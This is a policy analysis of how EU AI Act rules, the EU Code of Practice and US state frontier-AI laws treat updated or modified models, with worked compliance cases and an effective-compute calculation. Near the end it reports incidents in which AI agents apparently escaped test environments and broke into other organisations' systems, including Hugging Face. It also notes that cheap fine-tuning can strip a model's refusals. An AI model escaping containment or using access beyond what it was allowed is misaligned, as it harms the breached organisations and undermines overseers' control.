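The duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025. Under Article 111(3), providers of models placed on the market before that date have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The summer 2026 amendments that postponed the rules for high-risk systems did not change these dates.

Under the guidelines, the transitional period covers older models "throughout their entire lifecycle". The lifecycle includes everything the provider does after pre-training, so an update released in 2026 benefits from the 2027 deadline if the underlying model was on the market in time.

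Two hypothetical companies have models above 10^25 FLOP. One first sold its model in June 2025. In November 2026, after a year of reinforcement learning, it releases a version that is far better at finding software vulnerabilities. Under the Commission's reading, this is still the June 2025 model, and the company has until August 2027 to meet its duties for the new version. The other company released a weaker model in September 2025 and has had the same duties since that release.

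Article 111(2), the equivalent rule for older high-risk systems, ends the exemption when a system's design changes significantly. Article 111(3) has no such condition, but it only delays compliance, and the delay ends for everyone on the same day. It also seems to help only the original provider. An outsider whose changes to an old model passed the one-third threshold in 2026 would be the provider of the modified version. Because that version was put on the market after the cut-off, the outsider would presumably have to comply at once.

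Outsiders cannot easily tell how many current products benefit from the transitional period, because this depends on whether a new version comes from a new pre-training run, which developers often do not disclose. Wilson Sonsini advises providers to work out which of their models the period covers and to document the reasons. The Commission can ask for such records now, and it would be wise to start with products released in 2026 that legally count as 2025 models.

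### The argument over the threshold

The Commission set the threshold high so that most companies can adapt models without taking on a provider's duties. Its guidelines acknowledge that few modifications currently reach a third of the original compute. The rule is "primarily forward-looking", meant for a time when outsiders use far more compute to modify models than they do today.

There are good practical reasons for this. Very many companies and hobbyists fine-tune models, mostly to make them write in a house style or answer questions about a product, and they have no weapons specialists to call on. A company can also calculate compute for itself, usually before it starts. In The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, a Commission spokesperson calls the related 10^23 FLOP criterion fairly straightforward for companies to apply. The research group Epoch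 AI had by then identified at least 201 models that used that much compute, and possibly another 126. If each has even a few dozen modified versions, a regulator that wanted a capability judgment on every version would need thousands of judgments.

The Commission also argues that when an outsider modifies a model using more than a third of the original compute, the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how the risk will change, so the outsider should assess it. This implies that the original provider can foresee the effects of smaller modifications and should cover them in its own assessment. That division is fair for a developer that keeps its weights on its own servers, since it can see and limit what customers do. But a developer that publishes its weights has to predict everything strangers might do with 5% or even 30% of the original compute, and it cannot withdraw the weights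 if it is wrong.

Critics object that the amount of compute is a poor guide to the change in risk. The Commission partly agrees, calling training compute an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities, and the R1 figures illustrate the problem. Compute is an even weaker proxy for changes to safeguards, because a modifier can use very little of it to train a model to stop refusing dangerous requests, without teaching the model anything new. An outsider can also use a new harness to turn a chat model into an autonomous hacker, which scores zero on the Commission's indicator because it involves no training.

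Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, accept much of both arguments. They note that outsiders can raise a model's capabilities or remove its safety features, which can defeat rules aimed only at the original developer. But they worry that duties imposed directly on so many and such varied modifiers would be hard to enforce and would hold back innovation. They expect that the law will have to make original developers reduce the risks of later modification, for instance by limiting which modifications are possible. Regulating modifiers directly may also be justified where they can still raise the risk to an unacceptable level. Their other options include clearer liability law and voluntary guidance.

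Lowering the fraction would not settle the dispute. The Commission would have to set it at about 5% to cover an outsider's version of R1. That would include some large and harmless projects, such as teaching a model several new languages, but removing a model's refusals would still fall far below the threshold. A better solution would use the words "capabilities, or systemic risk", which are already in the guidelines. The Commission could publish examples of small modifications that it considers significant, such as training on attack code or on laboratory protocols for dangerous viruses, and ask only the people who make those modifications to test the result. Modifiers would lose some certainty, but this would matter to few of them.

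The Commission has promised to review the guidelines as soon as experience or technology makes that necessary, and it may amend or withdraw them. It does not appear to have done either yet. Its web page for the *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) offers only the edition of 18 July 2025. Mayer Brown (2026) dates the guidelines to 18 July 2026, which is probably a mistake for 2025. The AI Office, the Commission's department for these rules, has since published answers to frequently asked questions. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models*, these answers explain that modifiers' duties may depend on how much they change the model and who has operational control over the result.

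The compute limit in the one-third rule could also change if the Commission updates its threshold for systemic risk, now 10^25 FLOP. If a modifier does not know how much compute the original model used, the limit for models with systemic risk is a third of that threshold. Raising the threshold to 10^26 would let such a modifier use ten times as much compute before becoming a provider. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April 2026 that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, which dates from 2023 and which tens of models were about to pass. The Commission had not committed to doing so.

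## Reassessment during a model's life under the EU Code of Practice

In the European Commission's view, a company can keep training its own general-purpose model for years without creating a new one, but it may still have to test the model again. Article 55 of the AI Act sets the extra duties for models with systemic risk. These duties continue after release because systemic risks can arise throughout a model's lifecycle, according to the Act's preamble (reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Recital 110*). But Article 55 does not specify which updates require a new evaluation, or how soon.

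The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), published on 10 July 2025, supplies most of the missing detail on how a provider can meet Article 55. The Code is voluntary, and following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. A provider that does not sign must convince the European Commission that its own method is adequate.

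The experts who led the chapter's drafting expected it to apply to about 5 to 15 providers, according to a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. The Commission's list of signatories to the Code includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

### Lighter tests at trigger points

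Each signatory writes a safety framework that describes how the company assesses and reduces risk. The framework must name and justify the points at which the company will run "lighter-touch" evaluations, such as automated tests. The Code suggests defining these points by time, training compute, stage of development, user access, inference compute or "affordances", which include the tools and resources a model can use.

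These suggestions cover updates that the one-third rule does not, such as a new harness or wider access. But they are only examples, and the Code gives no numbers for them. A company could decide to test only after every doubling of training compute and on the first day of each quarter, then release a powerful new harness between tests without testing again. It would have to defend that choice to the AI Office, which receives an unredacted copy of the framework within five business days of the company approving it.

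The lighter tests do not have to meet the Code's standards for elicitation or outside review. The company considers the results alongside what it learns from users and serious incidents, then decides whether to test more widely or run a full assessment. The Code does not set a score at which it must do either.

### When a full assessment is due

In a full assessment, the company identifies the systemic risks, analyses them and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it must add safeguards and repeat the process. It has to consider at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; large-scale cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and humans losing control of a model.

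These tests must be much more rigorous than the lighter ones. Testers must elicit the model's capabilities at least as well as the relevant attackers could, and give it tools like those it will have in use. Independent evaluators must normally test the model too. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations.

A signatory must complete this process before it first releases a model and give the AI Office a Model Report, which explains why the company considers the risks acceptable. It must repeat the process and update the report if it has "reasonable grounds to believe" that this justification "has been materially undermined". Samwald and colleagues give five examples of such grounds:

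- One of the conditions that the company listed in its report as invalidating the justification has come true.
- The model's capabilities, tendencies or affordances have changed materially or will do so, for instance through further post-training, additional tools or more inference compute.
- People use the model in materially different ways, or developers have built it into different products.
- A serious incident or near miss has involved the model or a similar one.
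- New developments suggest that the earlier assessment was materially inaccurate, or evaluation methods have materially improved.

The last two can require a reassessment even if the company has changed nothing. Read literally, the second example would require a full assessment after a material improvement in translation, because it does not mention dangerous capabilities. A company would probably be right to answer that translation has no bearing on why it considers the risks acceptable, since the examples only illustrate the main test.

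That test compares the updated model with the justification in the current Model Report, not with the previous release. Small updates should therefore count together, which avoids the problem of successive 8% gains that each fall below a 10% trigger. The company can leave room for growth in its first assessment, and the Code requires a safety margin that allows for later capability improvements and for tests that failed to bring out the model's full ability. An update within a properly justified margin does not undermine the report.

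A company that deliberately changes a model must finish both the full assessment and the updated report before it makes the change available on the market. If the grounds for an update arise in any other way, the company has "a reasonable amount of time" after it becomes aware of them to finish both.

At least every six months, a company must also do a new full assessment of its most capable models on the market and send the AI Office an updated report based on it. The company can skip this if the model's capabilities, tendencies and affordances have not changed since the last report, if the company will release a more capable model in less than a month, or if the model qualifies as "similarly safe or safer".

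The first of these exemptions omits the word "materially", so a company that has given its flagship model new tools can't avoid the six-monthly report by calling the change small. This is probably the strongest part of the rule, because it requires so little judgment. However, the repeat assessment may be thin, because the company does not have to redo parts of earlier assessments that are "still appropriate", and it initially decides which parts those are.

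### Similarly safe or safer models

The Code reduces some duties for a model that poses no more risk than one that has already passed. The earlier model is called the safe reference model. Appendix 2, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces in full, sets three conditions for it:

- It completed a full assessment with an acceptable result and the AI Office has its Model Report, or it was on the market before the chapter's publication in July 2025.
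- The company knows enough about its design, abilities and safeguards. The Code assumes this for the company's own models. For another developer's model, the company can meet the condition with access to everything it would need for a full assessment, including the weights.
- Nothing else gives reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable.

Because of the exception for models from before July 2025, a reference model may never have had a full assessment under the Code. This matters less each year, since few new flagship models will score as low as one from early 2025.

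The company then has to show that the new model is similar to the reference model. It must not foresee any materially different way the new model could cause the harm in question. On lightweight benchmarks of both general and dangerous capabilities, the new model's scores must all be no higher than the reference model's, within a negligible margin of error, though the company may disregard minor increases that do not materially raise the risk. It must also know of no other difference, such as a weaker filter, that would foreseeably raise the risk materially. It must allow for measurement error.

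This test is fairly strict, because one markedly higher score could disqualify a model. Being weaker "on most tests", as Anthropic argued Claude Sonnet 5.5 was, would not be enough. The Code applies the comparison separately to each risk, so a model may qualify on biological weapons risk but not on cyberattack risk. A company can also compare two versions of the same model, because the Code treats each version as a separate model for this purpose.

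If a model qualifies for a particular risk, the company does not need independent evaluators for that risk, either in the full assessment or after release. If the model qualifies for every identified risk, the company can also skip the six-monthly updates and does not have to publish a summary of its Model Report. The company still has to run its own evaluations, so the provisions mainly reduce outside scrutiny.

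If the reference model later loses its status, perhaps because a new attack shows that its risks were never acceptable, the company has six months to find another reference model or complete the work it skipped. That is a long time to leave a model on sale when the evidence for its safety no longer holds, although the incident or attack responsible may separately require the company to update its Model Report sooner.

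It is less clear whether a model that qualified by comparison with a reference model can itself serve as the next one. A reference model must have "completed" the full process, and a model that skipped outside testing arguably has not. If the AI Office accepted such a model, each version could add a minor increase in capability, so that new versions are compared with models increasingly different from the one that outsiders tested.

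### Worked case: more training and a stronger harness

Suppose a company releases its best model on 1 February 2027, after a full assessment. In its Model Report, the company accepts the risk of cyberattacks because the model cannot carry out a long intrusion without expert help, and says that this justification would no longer hold if the model could. The company then spends ten weeks training the model with reinforcement learning on long programming tasks. It also builds a harness that gives the model a command line, a memory and fifty attempts at each task. It wants to release the updated model and the harness on 1 June.

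The update does not create a new model under the Commission's lifecycle rule, but the Code still applies. The company's framework should provide for lighter tests when the training ends and when the harness is ready, because the training and the harness affect the stage of development, the affordances and the inference compute. Suppose those tests show that the share of simulated intrusions the model completes without help has risen from 5% to 40%. The model then no longer has the limitation the report relied on, and post-training and new tools have materially changed its capabilities, so the company must complete a full assessment before 1 June.

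The company cannot reuse its old cyber results. It has to test the new weights with the new harness, because the Code requires testers to match the tools that users will have. It can probably reuse its research on who might want to attack power grids. The biological weapons results are harder to judge, because the training contained no biology but may still have affected the model's answers on it. The company should at least repeat the automated tests before relying on last winter's expert panel.

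The company probably cannot rely on the similar-model provisions. The higher cyber score rules out a comparison for cyberattacks, and a clear rise in general capabilities would rule it out for the other risks too. The company therefore needs independent evaluators. If it cannot find qualified ones despite an early search, it may proceed without them, but it must account for the added uncertainty.

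The table shows a workable timetable, which ignores public holidays and allows two weeks after the tests for analysis and writing. The first two dates are based on periods that the Code gives as examples, but the delivery deadlines are fixed.

| Provision | What the company does | By when (2027) |
|---|---|---|
| Appendix 3.5 | Opens a 20-business-day call for independent evaluators | 22 March |
| Appendix 3.4 | Starts 20 business days of evaluations | 19 April |
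| Measure 7.6 | Completes the full assessment and approves the updated report | 28 May, before the release on 1 June |
| Measure 7.7 | Sends the report to the AI Office | 4 June, or 25 June with the permitted delay |
| Measure 7.6 | Sends the next six-monthly report, unless an exemption applies | Early December |

The AI Office may receive the full report more than three weeks after customers receive the update. The Code allows an extra 15 business days for the full report if the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith and the company promptly sends an interim report with its reasons for proceeding. The Code does not require the AI Office to approve the update in advance.

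If the company released only the harness and left the weights unchanged, it would still have to reassess the model. The chapter applies to models rather than systems, but its glossary counts the same model with different tools as different versions of that model. The European Commission also confirms in its FAQ that the systemic-risk duties cover a model's autonomy and use as an agent.

The timing is different if a customer builds the harness. Because the company has not deliberately changed its model, it does not have to finish updating its report before the harness goes into use. It must update the report within a reasonable time after becoming aware that the new use may undermine its justification.

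### The provider judges first

The company in this example has a clear case because the cyber score rose eightfold. If the score had risen from 5% to 8%, the company would have to decide whether the change was material, knowing that a full assessment would take months of preparation and delay the release. Its evidence would come from tests it designed and ran at times it chose, and poor elicitation could hide a much larger gain.

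The Code limits this discretion somewhat. "Reasonable grounds" requires more than the company's own belief, and a regulator can presumably ask whether a careful company with the same results would have had doubts. Signatories must keep track of their key risk decisions so they can show them to the AI Office. Unless a model counts as similarly safe, they must also give independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. The evaluators may publish what they find, and the company can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days. A company that releases a much stronger update without reassessing it therefore risks having an outsider reveal the lapse, though only after release.

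It also matters who makes the judgment inside the company. The Code's template arrangement makes an executive who does not also run research or product development responsible for monitoring risk. This separation helps if the executive can delay a release. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) turns this part of the Code into a checklist.

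### What the AI Office can do about it

In the year before enforcement began on 2 August 2026, the European Commission treated signatories that had not yet fully implemented the Code as acting in good faith. The AI Office can now evaluate a model itself if the documents it demands are insufficient, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. In serious cases, it can restrict the model's availability. A provider that ignores a request, misleads the AI Office or obstructs an evaluation risks the same maximum fine as it would for other breaches.

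With these powers, the AI Office could ask for the test results behind a decision that an update was immaterial, then run its own tests on the updated model. But it may not know to ask, because a company that decides an update is immaterial does not have to report on it until the next six-monthly deadline. Until then, the AI Office depends on outside evaluators, press reports and informants to learn of a problem. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes an anonymous channel for whistleblowers and another for companies that build products on someone else's model. An employee who knows that managers dismissed a worrying test result could use the whistleblower channel.

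The AI Office is still building its capacity to test models. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reported in September that the Commission was developing its own secure test environments, and the European Commission's *Call for participants* invites experts to a workshop on embedded evaluations of models with systemic risk. Until the AI Office can run strong tests quickly, it will have trouble proving that a company underestimated an update.

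The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq gives 29 August. According to Mondaq, one set covered safety, security, external evaluations and monitoring after release, and the other covered copyright and training data. The questions on monitoring are the most relevant to updates, since a provider is supposed to use monitoring to notice when its Model Report is out of date.

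No publicly reported enforcement action has concerned a failure to reassess an update. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes a dispute about AI models accessing other organisations' systems. During tests in July, OpenAI's agents escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then reported that its models had accessed the systems of three organisations. In October, Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reported that the Commission had not established a breach or imposed a sanction. In early November, the AI Office sent both companies further questions about how many incidents had occurred and which had happened in Europe, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, said that opening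 investigations was also possible and that the companies themselves sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. This is a serious problem for a rule that relies on providers to notice changes first.

Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies to these incidents. The Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* accepts that the rules do not apply during testing, but argues that they do once a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission has another argument for updates, because its lifecycle rule treats an unreleased version of a model already on sale as part of that model. This makes it harder to claim that nothing has yet reached the market.

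The AI Office may be able to ask for reassessments without winning that argument. Under the Code, a serious incident involving a "similar model" can be grounds for updating the Model Report on a model already on the market, even if the model in the incident was never released. The AI Office could ask OpenAI and Anthropic which of their released models resemble the ones that escaped, and whether the companies have reassessed them.

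## Substantially modified frontier models in US state law

Under EU rules, updates to at least the most capable models lead to a new risk assessment, while US state laws on the same models mostly lead to a published document. California passed the first of these state laws, *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025. Its main duties took effect on 1 January 2026, and New York and Illinois have since copied its wording on modified models.

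Under SB 53, a developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys "a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". The law defines "frontier model" and "deploy", but it does not define "substantially modified". A court could look to an older California law, which requires documentation of training data before the release of a "substantial modification" to a generative AI system. But that law has a different purpose, so the words need not mean the same thing in both laws.

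### What counts as a frontier model

A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. The count includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" by the developer. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* also treats the count as cumulative.

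Later training can therefore bring a model under the law for the first time. If a company trains a model with 9×10^25 operations and then adds 2×10^25 of reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1×10^26. The result is a new frontier model and the company owes a report, even if the model has barely improved. Above 10^26, the law sets no further compute threshold, so another 2×10^25 operations would require a report only if they modified the model "substantially".

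The law applies to a developer that has itself used, or intends to use, enough compute to train a frontier model. Someone who downloads such a model and fine-tunes it with little compute is probably outside the law, even though the model's total training compute is far above 10^26 operations. The EU's one-third rule at least provides a test for whether such a person is covered.

"Deploy" means making a model available to third parties, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it, so an update that only the company's own staff use needs no transparency report. Large developers must instead send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

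### Publishing and testing

The basic report has seven items: the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the release date, the model's languages, its types of output, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. None of them requires a dangerous capability assessment.

Developers with annual revenue above $500 million, counting affiliates, must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the role of outside evaluators and any other steps they took under their safety framework. A catastrophic risk is the risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with weapons, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. A system card containing the required information satisfies the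 duty to publish.

Even for large developers, the clause on reports requires summaries of assessments that the company conducted under its own framework, rather than any tests. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written shortly before the bill passed, explains that developers must describe "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks. The bill sets no particular standard for those disclosures.

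A company that substantially modifies a model could therefore argue that it may publish last year's test results and explain why it still relies on them. The opposing argument is that the summaries must concern risks from "the frontier model", which for an update presumably means the modified version. That reading is fair, but it would be a weak basis for ordering the company to run tests it never promised.

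Any promise to retest an updated model has to come from the framework that a large developer must write, publish and comply with. The framework must explain how the developer assesses whether a model has dangerous capabilities, how it reviews those assessments when deciding to deploy, and how it determines that a model is "substantially modified enough" to need a new report. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025) shortens the last item to "revisiting and updating" the framework. This leaves out how developers decide that a model has been substantially modified, which is the part that matters most for updates.

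If a developer commits in its framework to a full assessment after a certain gain in capability, skipping that assessment violates SB 53, and the state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation. This gives legal force to a company policy that used to be voluntary. However, $1 million is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue, and an earlier version of the bill allowed $10 million. The penalty clause does not mention smaller frontier developers, although they must also publish reports.

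The company can also change its framework without the state's approval, but it must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. It could loosen its definition of a substantial modification a week before releasing an update and publish the new definition three weeks after the release. In the meantime, it would have to avoid materially misleading statements about its compliance.

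A framework may also use different triggers for publishing and testing. A company could commit to publishing a report for every named version but to running a full assessment only when it judges that capabilities have risen significantly. SB 53 would require the company to keep both commitments, but not to adopt a stricter trigger for testing.

### The fixed number in SB 1047

The California Legislature had earlier tried to set numerical thresholds. Its *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which Newsom vetoed, would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Fine-tuning such a model would have created another covered model if it used at least 3×10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Whoever did the fine-tuning would have taken on a developer's duties.

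Below that threshold, a modified copy could still count as a "covered model derivative". The category also included unmodified copies, copies modified in ways other than fine-tuning, and copies combined with other software. The original developer needed a testing procedure for evaluating, with reasonable care, whether derivatives posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also had to describe how its tests accounted for later modifications, including new tools and the removal of safeguards.

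The threshold in SB 1047 would have helped decide who was responsible for a modified model, but the original developer's testing procedure would have had to account for changes both above and below it. The bill would also have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, which SB 53 does not do.

The line had a drafting problem. The clause on lightly fine-tuned copies covered only fine-tuning that cost more than $10 million. If someone spent $50,000 training a model to stop refusing dangerous requests, the copy would have been neither a new covered model nor a fine-tuned derivative under a literal reading, though it might have counted as a derivative once somebody combined it with other software. *SB 1047*, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of another version of the bill, lists the 3×10^25 line without a cost condition.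 Legislators may have added the condition later and mistakenly applied it to the clause on lightly fine-tuned copies as well.

A fixed threshold also becomes stricter as training compute grows. 3×10^25 operations is 30% of the original compute for a model trained with 10^26, close to the EU's threshold of one third, but only 3% for a model trained with 10^27. The bill allowed for this by letting a state agency set a new threshold from 2027.

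### An open standard or a number

A developer can check a compute number before training starts, and managers who want to release an update cannot reinterpret it. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to consider similar advantages when it reviews the definition of "frontier model" each year, including whether developers can apply the definition early, whether it is simple and whether outsiders can verify it. The term "substantially modified" has none of these qualities, but the legislature did not ask for a review of it.

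The argument for an open standard is that a compute threshold can miss important updates, such as DeepSeek's step from V3-Base to R1. SB 1047's threshold for fine-tuning was about 180 times the compute used in that step. An open standard can cover such a gain in capability however the developer achieved it, and can exclude large but harmless projects. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, Newsom asked in his SB 1047 veto statement for an approach "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". That fits an open standard better than a fixed compute threshold for fine-tuning.

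SB 53 sets an open-ended standard and has each large developer write its own test. Outsiders can at least read the test and compare it with what the developer does. But two developers can adopt very different tests and both comply, and a vague test such as "we consider all relevant factors" would be hard to violate. Official examples would help, as they would in the EU.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill introduced in February, would have protected developers from liability for critical harms that they did not cause intentionally or recklessly, provided they published a safety protocol and a transparency report. A developer could have skipped both documents if it did not reasonably foresee "any material difference" in capabilities or critical risks between its model and one it had already evaluated.

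Unlike SB 53, this wording specifies the baseline. Because the earlier model must have gone through an evaluation, a series of small updates should eventually add up to a material difference. However, the developer only has to predict the difference, and could do so without testing the new model. The bill also called for developers to describe how they decide when a model presents "material new risks" that need additional assessments. This provision directly addresses retesting, whereas SB 53 covers only when a modification requires disclosure.

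### New York and Illinois

New York's original RAISE Act did not require a transparency report, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) replaced most of that act with text based on SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois followed with SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 7 July 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

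All three laws use the wording quoted from SB 53 above, count later training towards the 10^26-operation threshold in the same way, and leave "substantially modified" undefined. They differ in their dates and in who can add detail or check compliance.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report on a substantially modified model | From 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2027 |
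| Large developer must publish its own test for "substantially modified" | From 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2028 |
| Maximum civil penalty for a large developer | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Added source of detail or checking | Yearly state review of other definitions | State office with power to make rules | Yearly independent audit from 2028 |

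New York can do the most to clarify "substantially modified." A new office in its Department of Financial Services may adopt rules to implement the act and consider additional publication requirements. That power looks wide enough to cover a rule on which updates count as substantial modifications. New York also requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the developer handles each topic, while California and Illinois ask only how the developer "approaches" it. The office would therefore have a stronger argument than those states that a one-sentence test for modifications is inadequate.

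The Illinois act's clause on transparency reports has no start date of its own, so it presumably applies when the act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The duty to have a framework starts a year later. During 2027, large developers will therefore have to summarise assessments made under a framework that Illinois does not yet require. This should matter little in practice, since the same companies already need a framework in California.

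The Illinois audit could matter more for updates. The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the company published, and must report material deviations from the law's requirements. An auditor could discover that a company released a much stronger version of a model without applying its own test for modifications. But the audit checks compliance, so an auditor who thought the test itself was too lax might have no reason to record a violation. California's legislators removed a similar audit requirement, which would have started in 2030, from SB 53 before they passed it.

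Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three laws form a de facto national standard, since developers will offer their models in all three states. If New York writes a good rule on substantial modifications, companies may well follow it everywhere, though California's courts could still interpret the phrase differently.

### Three updates under the text

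Suppose a large developer sells a model that it trained with 2×10^26 operations, and it has already published a report. It then considers three updates. SB 53 applies in each case, and the results would be the same under the other two laws once they are in force, unless New York adopts its own rule.

A developer that uses 10^23 operations to train its model on recent news and make it less wordy probably does not have to publish a new report, because "substantially" has to exclude some changes and a routine refresh like this is an obvious candidate. The answer is less clear if the refresh also gives the model speech output. The old report would then be wrong about one of its seven required items, but SB 53 has no separate duty to correct it. If the developer refreshes the model every month for a year, it is also unclear whether it should compare each version with last month's or with the one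 in its last report, because SB 53 does not specify which is the "existing frontier model".

**A large reinforcement learning run.** The developer spends 6×10^25 operations training the model on long programming tasks, and it becomes much better at finding software vulnerabilities. A report is almost certainly required. The definition of "frontier model" groups reinforcement learning with "other material modifications", but that wording isn't enough on its own, because it would make every small round of fine-tuning material too. A better argument is that the law is about catastrophic risks, including cyberattacks, and the update plausibly raises one. SB 1047's compute threshold would also have covered this run, assuming it cost more than $10 million. If the developer achieved the same gain with 6×10^23 operations, only the open standard could cover it, and only if the developer or a court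 looked at capabilities instead of compute. In both cases, whether the developer must run new tests before release depends on its framework.

**A new agent harness on unchanged weights.** The developer gives the model a command line, long-term memory and many attempts at each task. SB 53's text probably does not require a report, but this is the hardest of the three cases. The law defines a frontier model by its training and refers to "other software" as something separate that people can combine with a model. The developer's lawyers would point out that SB 1047 expressly included such combinations among its derivatives and SB 53 does not. The argument for requiring a report is that SB 53 defines an AI model as a "system that varies in its level of autonomy", that a harness can increase this autonomy, and that the law calls for a liberal reading that serves its purposes.

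If a large developer's framework treated major new tools as substantial modifications, that would settle the harness case, because the developer would have to follow its framework. Even without such a commitment, the developer would risk breaking the ban on materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk if it kept assuring customers that the model could not carry out a long cyberattack after its own tests with the harness showed that it could.

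### Official guidance and federal law

The Department of Technology must complete its first review by 1 January 2027, but its recommendations go to the legislature and cover only who and what counts as "frontier". Law firms' guidance doesn't settle what counts as a substantial modification either. National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (July 2026) tells companies that they must report on any "new or substantially modified" model and advises them on whether the law covers them, but doesn't suggest how to judge an update. A developer that wants to be safe can publish a short report for every release that customers would notice, which takes little extra work once it has a system card.

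Newsom presented SB 53 as a model for other states in the absence of a comprehensive federal framework. If Congress passed one, it could displace the state rules. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal body. California and New York also let their agencies accept compliance with a similar federal standard, but only for reporting safety incidents, so the rule on modified models would still apply.

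Illinois goes further. Its emergency management agency must designate federal laws or guidance that meet certain conditions, and a developer that follows one counts as complying with the whole act to the extent that it meets the federal standard. The conditions require equivalent incident reporting, independent audits, and measures that address catastrophic risk in ways "substantially equivalent" to the Illinois act, but they do not mention reports on modified models. The agency could read "substantially equivalent" as requiring a rule on updates. If it did not, a developer might be able to release a substantially modified model in Illinois without the report that the act otherwise requires.

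## Effective compute and elapsed time as triggers

SB 53 lets each large developer decide in its own framework which updates need new tests. The first three companies to write such frameworks, in 2023 and 2024, planned to test again once a model's effective compute had grown by a fixed multiple, and two of them also set an interval in months. Anthropic kept rules of this kind until February 2026.

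The companies expressed the multiple in effective compute, which converts an improvement in performance into the extra training compute that would have produced it. A company that learns to train twice as efficiently can build a stronger model with the same number of operations, so a count of actual operations, though simpler, would miss the improvement.

### Measuring a gain in effective compute

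Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) has the clearest definition of effective compute. A K-fold gain means that the new model performs as well on relevant tasks as the baseline model would have if its developer had used K times as much training compute. If a company doubles its compute and also doubles the efficiency of its training method, K is 4. The EU's one-third rule counts operations, so it would include only the doubled compute.

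To calculate K, a developer needs a scaling law, a formula fitted to earlier models that predicts performance from training compute. The usual measure of performance is loss, which is lower the better a model predicts the next token in text it has not seen. Suppose that models trained by the baseline method follow this law:

L(C) = a × C^−0.05

Here C is training compute, a is a constant, and the exponent is only an illustration. If the baseline model has loss L₀ and the new model has loss L₁, then solving for the multiple of compute gives:

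K = (L₀ / L₁)^20

If loss is proportional to compute to the power −0.05, the ratio of two models' effective compute is the inverse ratio of their losses raised to the power 20 (1/0.05). Quadrupling effective compute multiplies loss by 4^−0.05, or about 0.933, a drop of about 6.7%. If the baseline model's loss is 2.00, an updated model reaches 4× at a loss of about 1.866.

With a target that narrow, small errors matter a great deal. An updated model with a loss of 1.88 has a K of about 3.4, and one with a loss of 1.86 has a K of about 4.3. Their losses differ by about 1%, yet a 4× rule would require new tests only for the second. The exponent matters just as much. The same 6.7% fall in loss means a gain of 5.7× if the exponent's true value is 0.04, but only 3.2× if it is 0.06.

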